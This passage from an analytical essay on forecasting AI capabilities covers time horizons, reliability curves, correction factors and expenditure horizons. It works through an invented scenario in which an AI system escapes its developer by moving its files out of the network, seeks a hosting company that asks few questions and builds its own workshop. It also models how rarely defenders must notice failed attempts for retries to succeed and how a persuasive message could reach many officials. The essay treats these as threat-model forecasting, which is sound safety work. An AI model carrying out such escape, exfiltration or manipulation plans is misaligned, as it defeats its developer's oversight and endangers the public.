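| Constant failure rate | about 70 | 35 minutes | 22 months |
| Weibull, shape 0.9 | about 110 | 22 minutes | 24 months |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | about 1,160 | 2 minutes | 37 months |

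The waits assume a doubling time of 3.6 months and a curve that keeps its shape as models improve. On any of these curves, a system that succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person a week can succeed 99 times in 100 only at tasks that take a few minutes, or at best about half an hour. A forecaster who uses the ordinary 50% horizon for a one-attempt step could predict that step two or three years too early.

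The curves can differ so much because they make similar predictions in the range the data cover, so the data do little to show which is right. For a four-hour task and a 40-hour horizon, they give success rates between 84 and 93 percent. Hamilton compared the Weibull and logistic curves on 14 language models, and each curve was the better fit for seven. Hamilton estimates that telling them apart on very easy tasks would take more than 10,000 tasks.

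Hamilton's work persuaded Ord to stop assuming a constant hazard rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord notes that the Weibull shape parameter was below 1 for every AI model tested and lower still for people, at about 0.37. If a person and an AI system had the same 50 percent horizon, the person would therefore do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull to METR's curve but considers the 99 percent horizon deeply uncertain.

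### What success rates can't show about risk within a task

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved that the curves can't establish whether AI systems become less likely to fail as a task goes on. The curves compare different tasks of different lengths, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve as a falling risk of failure. A falling risk would matter a great deal, because a system that survived the first weeks of a long operation would then probably finish it.

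Suppose a system has a 10 percent chance of failing in each hour of an easy task and a 50 percent chance in each hour of a hard one, and half the tasks of each length are easy. It completes 70 percent of one-hour tasks, 53 percent of two-hour tasks and 43 percent of three-hour tasks. The apparent risk of failure falls from 30 percent in the first hour to 24 percent in the second and 19 percent in the third because easy tasks make up a growing share of the successes, even though the hourly risk within each task stays constant. Ord warned of this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao showed that METR's curve could arise even if the risk rose within every task.

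Repeated runs of the same task give more information about how the risk of failure changes as a task goes on. If the risk is constant, succeeding twice at a task is as hard as succeeding once at a task twice as long. If the risk falls during the task, succeeding twice is harder than that, and if it rises, succeeding twice is easier. For the five leading models in METR's original data, succeeding twice was easier, which points to a rising risk, the opposite of what Hamilton and Ord had inferred. In METR's enlarged suite, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Zhao's method also assumes that difficulty varies in the same way at every task length, and the apparent rise could occur because human time is an imprecise measure of difficulty. To settle the question, researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths.

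The early errors that Wang and colleagues found are only weak evidence that the risk of error falls during a run. They looked for the earliest error in each run, and a run can continue long after it has gone wrong, so their method would tend to place errors early even if the risk did not fall.

METR doesn't report 99 percent horizons. In the January 2026 post for METR, Kwa wrote that nobody can fit them without much larger and better test sets. Each range of task lengths would need about 300 very different tasks, with faults in far fewer than 1 percent of them. If 2 percent of the tasks were broken, even a perfect system would score 98 percent, and its 99 percent horizon would come out as zero. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow about as fast as the 50 and 80 percent horizons have. OpenAI's figures for its own research give some reason to doubt this, since the task length that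 agents completed 80 percent of the time barely grew between March and October 2026. If the 99 percent horizon behaves the same way in real work, the waits in the table are too short.

### When a low success rate is enough

Many scenarios don't require anything near 99 percent reliability. Kwa and colleagues could not rule out that a system able to do month-long tasks, even at 50 percent reliability, could cause catastrophic harm. A message that convinces one person in 100 is nearly useless against a particular official, but an AI system that sent it to 10,000 people would convince about 100. Copies of a model tend to fail together on a single task, but people have different weaknesses, so trying many people should help more than trying one person many times.

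A single attempt can also be more likely to succeed than the 50 percent figure suggests, because a system may complete some tasks near its time horizon every time, as GPT-5 did. If the step involves only software, an operator can rehearse it on a copy to find out whether the system completes it reliably. Rehearsal is less useful for persuading a particular official, because practice on other people shows only roughly how that official will respond.

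Most real steps fall somewhere between one attempt and unlimited attempts, depending on whether anybody notices a failure. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, and after a failed try there is a probability d that somebody notices and puts an end to the attempts. If the tries are independent and the AI system keeps going, its chance of eventually succeeding is

p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

If a system has a 10 percent chance of success per try and can keep trying until defenders notice a failure, it succeeds 10 percent of the time when they notice every failure, 18 percent when they notice half, and 69 percent when they notice one in 20. If defenders notice every failure, raising the chance per try to 50 percent would help the system less than reducing the share of failures they notice to one in 20.

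In the escape scenario, the AI system probably gets only about one attempt at moving files out of the developer's network, because the developer can search its records and tighten its security after the first alarm. The system has more chances to find a hosting company that asks few questions, because a refusal does little harm to its plan unless the companies warn one another.

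## How can a scenario estimate be corrected for these steps?

A forecaster can correct for one of these steps by replacing the hours with a measure that suits the step better, or by multiplying the hours by a correction factor. A new measure usually describes the step more accurately, but it makes the date harder to calculate because few other measures have a doubling time as well studied as the time horizon's.

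### Counting pieces and links

For a step that many copies of an AI can share, the forecaster can replace the total human working time with the length of the longest piece that can't be split, the number of pieces, and a description of what has to pass between them. The number of pieces shows how many copies the operator needs.

The links between pieces of work are the hard part to estimate. Suppose 10,000 copies each spend an hour reading one document and writing a short note about it. If the operator only wants to know which documents mention a certain company, each copy adds a line to a list, and combining the results takes minutes. If the operator wants to know which documents contradict one another, there are almost 50 million pairs to check. At a minute a pair, that takes more than 800,000 hours, about 80 times as long as the reading. Both jobs have the same number of pieces, so a forecaster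 can't use that number to tell how long the linking will take. Nobody has measured how long a typical link takes, so this part of the estimate remains a judgement.

### Success rates on the skill itself

When a step is short but hard for AI systems, such as an office errand, the simplest correction is to replace human working time with the share of similar tasks that AI systems complete. OpenAI records this share separately for different kinds of research work.

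Repeated measurements of a success rate can also help estimate when agents will reach a higher one. On OpenAI's research tasks of two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 to 46 percent in the seven months to October 2026, a gain of about 0.15 a month in log-odds. If that pace held, agents would reach 90 percent about 16 months later, in early 2028. Two measurements are a weak basis for a trend, but the method works for any skill that somebody tests regularly.

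The result depends on what counts as success. METR's *Notes* reports that project maintainers would reject roughly half of recent AI agents' code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. An agent that passes 80 percent of the time may therefore produce acceptable work only 40 percent of the time. On METR's curve, that drop is the same as making the task eight times as long, or losing about eleven months of AI progress.

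Percentages also hide large differences in reliability near 100 percent. In a survey of ways to measure AI ability, METR (2026) describes counting "nines" of reliability instead, using −log₁₀(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. A 90 percent success rate has one nine, 99 percent has two and 99.9 percent has three. This suits steps that allow only one attempt, because each extra nine means a tenth as many failures.

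A success rate has to be measured by testing, and it applies only to work like the work tested. Nobody can let an AI system try to escape from its developer 100 times to measure how often it succeeds.

### Difficulty worked out from AI results

Exam boards can tell how hard a question is from which students get it right, without timing anyone. The statistical method they use, item response theory, also works for AI systems:

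log-odds of success = a × (θ − b)

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply the task separates strong systems from weak ones. When θ equals b, the system has a 50% chance of passing the task. Software estimates all three from a table of which systems passed which tasks. The Rasch model, a simpler version, uses the same a for every task. Nguyen and Fithian suggest plotting these ability scores instead of time horizons when there is doubt that human time measures difficulty.

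But an ability score of 1.7 is hard to interpret without knowing the test. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) converted such scores back into hours. It combined results from METR's original 170 tasks and four other benchmarks, which cover software repairs, machine learning contests, office work and hacking puzzles. On METR's tasks, each extra unit of difficulty went with 2.26 times as much human time, and this relation explained 81 percent of the variation in the logarithm of human time. *BRIDGE* then used the relation to estimate human times for the other benchmarks from AI results alone. With these estimates, the time horizon doubled about every six months.

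A forecaster can use the same conversion to find a correction factor. Suppose a two-hour office workflow is as hard for AI systems as METR tasks that take people 100 hours. BRIDGE would assign the workflow 100 hours. That figure is far too high as a prediction of how long people take, but it is the right one to compare with a software time horizon. Dividing it by the two hours people need gives a correction factor of 50.

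The method can't reliably rate a task that every system fails, so Liu and colleagues left such tasks out of their hacking benchmark. Many of the steps that decide a scenario's date also haven't yet been completed by any AI system. The figure of 81 percent is compatible with severalfold errors on single tasks, since METR's tasks range from seconds to many hours.

### Measuring in money

Some steps have no clear point of success. An AI system that makes training more efficient can always improve it further. For such problems, METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and skilled people would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget the agent gets better results, and above it people do. The measure assumes that an agent's returns diminish faster than people's as the budget grows.

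METR estimated how much human work it takes to make progress in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on fixed hardware. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than two. METR interviewed two leading contributors, had an AI model estimate the work behind each record, and calculated that people need about 16 hours for each 1 percent improvement. At $150 an hour, that is roughly $2,500. The contributors said most of their time went into ideas that failed, so a forecaster who timed only the final change to the code would get a much lower figure.

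Six AI models then tried to improve on a record from March 2026, each with a budget of up to $10,000. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. Opus 4.8 made a real improvement of about 1.5 percent, which gave it an expenditure horizon of $3,300. GPT-5.5 improved on the record by about 1 percent, for a horizon of $2,300. METR puts the value of all human work on the project at about $250,000.

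These amounts depend heavily on the estimate of human costs:

| Human cost of a 1 percent improvement | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the human cost changes Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold. The measure is therefore better for comparing models than for stating how much any one model can do.

An operator also can't double the gain by running an agent twice. METR compares agents to apple pickers who work cheaply but can reach only the lower branches. Once those branches are bare, more pickers of the same height don't help. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the program, mostly by varying a few settings. The contest's maintainer would accept about 70 percent of the two models' ideas but described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

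For scenarios in which AI systems speed up AI research, one advantage of the expenditure horizon over human hours is that it counts experiments, which made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most agents' runs. But it only works for problems with a numerical score and fairly steady progress, which rules out staying hidden or winning trust. It also measures agents working alone, and it has no value once agents beat people at every budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the trial didn't include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, so the amounts may already be out of date.

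Whether money should replace hours more widely depends on how fast AI costs are rising. Ord argues that if the cost of running the best agents grows faster than their time horizons, part of the progress on METR's chart comes from higher spending. Redwood Research finds that models complete tasks at their 50 percent horizon for roughly 3 percent of the human cost, and that this share has not risen. At $150 an hour, a 300-hour project costs $45,000 in wages, and 3 percent of that is $1,350. If Redwood Research is right, cost seldom determines whether an AI system can do a step near its horizon, unless the step needs expensive experiments.

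### Trials with people and robots

The best evidence about physical work, and about work that people and AI systems do together, comes from trying it. METR's *Notas de investigación* describes a pilot from November 2026 in which METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster. Because the pilot fixed the human hours and measured what people achieved in them, nobody had to guess how long the task would take.

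Robot trials usually report a success rate. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. If that rate applies to each part and the errors are independent, the robot would have a 44 percent chance of sorting 20 parts in a row without a mistake. Although the trial is good evidence about sorting parts, it is very weak evidence about handling living cells.

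For dangerous work, researchers have to test a harmless substitute, which may be easier or harder than the real step.

### Why hours are still worth keeping

All of these replacements require somebody to test the skill or something close to it, but human time can give a forecast for a task that no AI system has attempted. This matters for catastrophe scenarios because many of the steps are too dangerous to rehearse. METR notes that if an agent's time horizon were the same on every kind of task, anyone could predict its performance on a new task without a test. Horizons vary too much across fields for this, but within software they are stable enough to be useful.

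Hours are also easy to understand because most people have a sense of what a week's work involves, independent of any AI test. The meaning of a 60 percent score depends entirely on which questions the test contains. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, covers a wider range than METR's tasks, but its points have no similar meaning outside the tests.

Nguyen and Fithian list questions to ask before relying on such a scale. Besides predictiveness and comparability, they ask whether the tasks represent the real work, whether a single number can describe a system's ability, and whether the hours mean the same thing for every task and are well measured. A connected software project passes most of these checks, though few times have been measured for tasks longer than a few days. A software horizon fails the first check for laboratory work.

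Human working time would also be more informative if METR scored tasks differently. Currently, an agent fails an eight-hour task even if it does almost as well as a person does in eight hours. If METR compared the agent's score with the scores people reach after two, four and six hours, the agent might get credit for six hours' work. METR would need fewer runs to tell two models apart, but it would have to measure people's progress throughout the task.

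### How far an error moves the date

If a step turns out to need a horizon k times as long as the forecaster assumed, and the horizon doubles every D months, the date moves by

change in date = D × log₂ k

A factor above 1 makes the date later, and a factor below 1 makes it earlier. A forecaster can work out the effect of an error without knowing today's horizon, because the formula doesn't include it.

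| Factor k | Change with a doubling time of 3.6 months | Change with a doubling time of 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 months | 7 months |
| 10 | 12 months | 23 months |
| 50 | 20 months | 40 months |
| 200 | 28 months | 54 months |
| 10,000 | 48 months | 93 months |

Part of the delay that a correction adds may already have passed. With a 40-hour horizon and a doubling time of 3.6 months, AI systems would have reached even odds on a two-hour software task about 16 months ago. A correction factor of 50 moves that date 20 months later, to only about five months from now.

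The rule assumes that horizons for the kind of work in question grow as fast as those for software. METR's *Featured Research* describes this as generally true of the nine benchmarks METR studied. If horizons in a field grow more slowly than those for software, the factor increases over time and the rule gives too early a date.

### An invented scenario with five steps

Suppose an AI system escapes from its developer and sets up a workshop to make parts for its own computers. The scenario and its human working times are invented. The escape (step E) would take a human eight hours, and the AI needs a 99 percent chance of succeeding on its first try. For the other steps, a 50 percent chance is enough. AI systems start with a time horizon of 40 hours, which doubles every 3.6 months.

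| Step | Human working time | Wait before correction | Software task of equal difficulty | Wait after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Write the workshop's control software, one connected project | 300 hours | 10 months | 300 hours | 10 months |
| B. Read 10,000 technical documents, an hour each | 10,000 hours | 29 months | About 1 hour, plus merging | None for the reading |
| C. Register with a supplier through office software whose screens keep changing | 2 hours | None | About 100 hours | 5 months |
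| D. Do skilled factory work | 400 hours | 12 months | No figure in hours | Unknown |
| E. Move its files out of the developer's network | 8 hours | None | About 1,600 hours | 19 months |

Before correction, the reading looks by far the hardest step because it would take a human 10,000 hours. It alone determines the forecast date for the whole scenario, 29 months away. The forecaster would probably pay little attention to the two short steps, which AI systems seem able to do already.

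Step A stays at 300 hours because it is the kind of work METR's tasks measure. Step B falls to the time one document takes, though on METR's curve the copies would still make mistakes in roughly 400 of the 10,000 documents. Step C rises by a factor of 50, which is within the gap METR found between software and visual computer use in 2025. Step E rises by a factor of 200, the ratio between the 50 and 99 percent horizons on METR's curve.

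The escape now comes last among the steps that have a figure. The scenario's date moves from 29 months away to 19, even though two of the three changed figures went up. The new date holds only if the factory work is ready by then.

The plan would still not work reliably at nineteen months. By then the horizon would be 1,600 hours, which gives the system about an 81 percent chance of completing the control software and, if success on office work falls with task length as it does on software, about a 92 percent chance of completing the supplier registration. With a 99 percent chance of escape, the chance of completing all three steps is about 74 percent, assuming that they are independent and the system gets one try at each. Retrying the software would raise that chance.

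### Changing the assumptions

The table below changes one assumption at a time and shows which step comes last, leaving out the factory work.

| Assumption | Last step | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| As above | E, the escape | 19 months |
| Doubling time of 7 months | E | 37 months |
| Starting horizon of 17 hours | E | 24 months |
| Starting horizon of 220 hours | E | 10 months |
| Factor of 100 for the supplier registration | E | 19 months |
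| Factor of 70 for the escape | E | 14 months |
| Factor of 1,160 for the escape | E | 28 months |
| Escape needs only 90 percent reliability | A, the control software | 10 months |
| Merging the documents takes 3,000 connected hours | B, the documents | 22 months |

The starting horizons of 17 and 220 hours give the 40-hour figure the same proportional uncertainty that Lee reports for METR's measurement of Opus 4.6. Changing the starting horizon, or a doubling time shared by all the steps, moves the dates but doesn't change the order of the steps.

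The doubling time may not stay constant either, since AI models are already speeding up development at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR saw no evidence there of a major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. If the first doubling took 3.6 months and each later one was 10 percent shorter than the last, the wait for the escape would shrink from 19 months to about 15. Even a step needing a million times today's horizon would then be less than three years away, so large correction factors would matter much less, but nobody has shown that progress follows such a curve.

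Under nearly every assumption, reading the documents is no longer the hardest step. It remains the hardest only if merging the notes takes one connected effort of more than 1,600 hours. That could happen if the documents describe a single complicated machine that somebody has to understand all at once, in which case the forecaster was wrong to treat the step as divisible.

The supplier registration matters more than its two hours suggest, but it is unlikely to delay the scenario. The wait until AI systems can do it would be longer than for the control software only if it were over 150 times harder than software work of the same length, and longer than for the escape only if it were over 800 times harder. Scores on computer work have risen since 2025, and if the factor is 20 or less, AI systems already have at least an even chance of completing the registration. If computer use improved only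 half as fast as software, with a doubling time of about seven months, the wait would be nine months, slightly shorter than for the control software.

The escape's place in the order depends on how reliable the system has to be. At 96 percent, the escape and the control software arrive at about the same time, and below that the software comes last. On METR's curve, each tenfold cut in the failure rate adds about 14 months. A forecaster should therefore ask why the step needs 99 percent reliability before trusting the 19-month estimate. An AI system that cared little about being caught might try with a much lower chance of success. If the 99 percent horizon doubled only every seven months, the wait would be 37 months instead of 19.

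The control software may also be harder than a forecaster would expect from its hours. If the 33-fold gap that Naam found between test-based projections and real work at OpenAI applied here, it would add 18 months to the wait for the software, for a total of 29. But up to a factor of ten of that gap could come from timing experts, and a forecaster who has estimated a newcomer's hours shouldn't count that part. Removing the full factor of ten leaves a factor of 3.3, which adds about six months. If only the software needs this correction, the wait for it rises to between 17 and 29 months, and it may well come last. If the escape also resembles real work more than a test, both dates move later and the escape still comes last.

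The factory work could change any of these dates. A practiced technician could start today and finish the 400 hours in ten weeks, but if the AI system has to rely on beginners or robots, the forecaster has no date for this step. The 19-month estimate therefore applies to the scenario only if the system already has a person or machine that can do the manual work.
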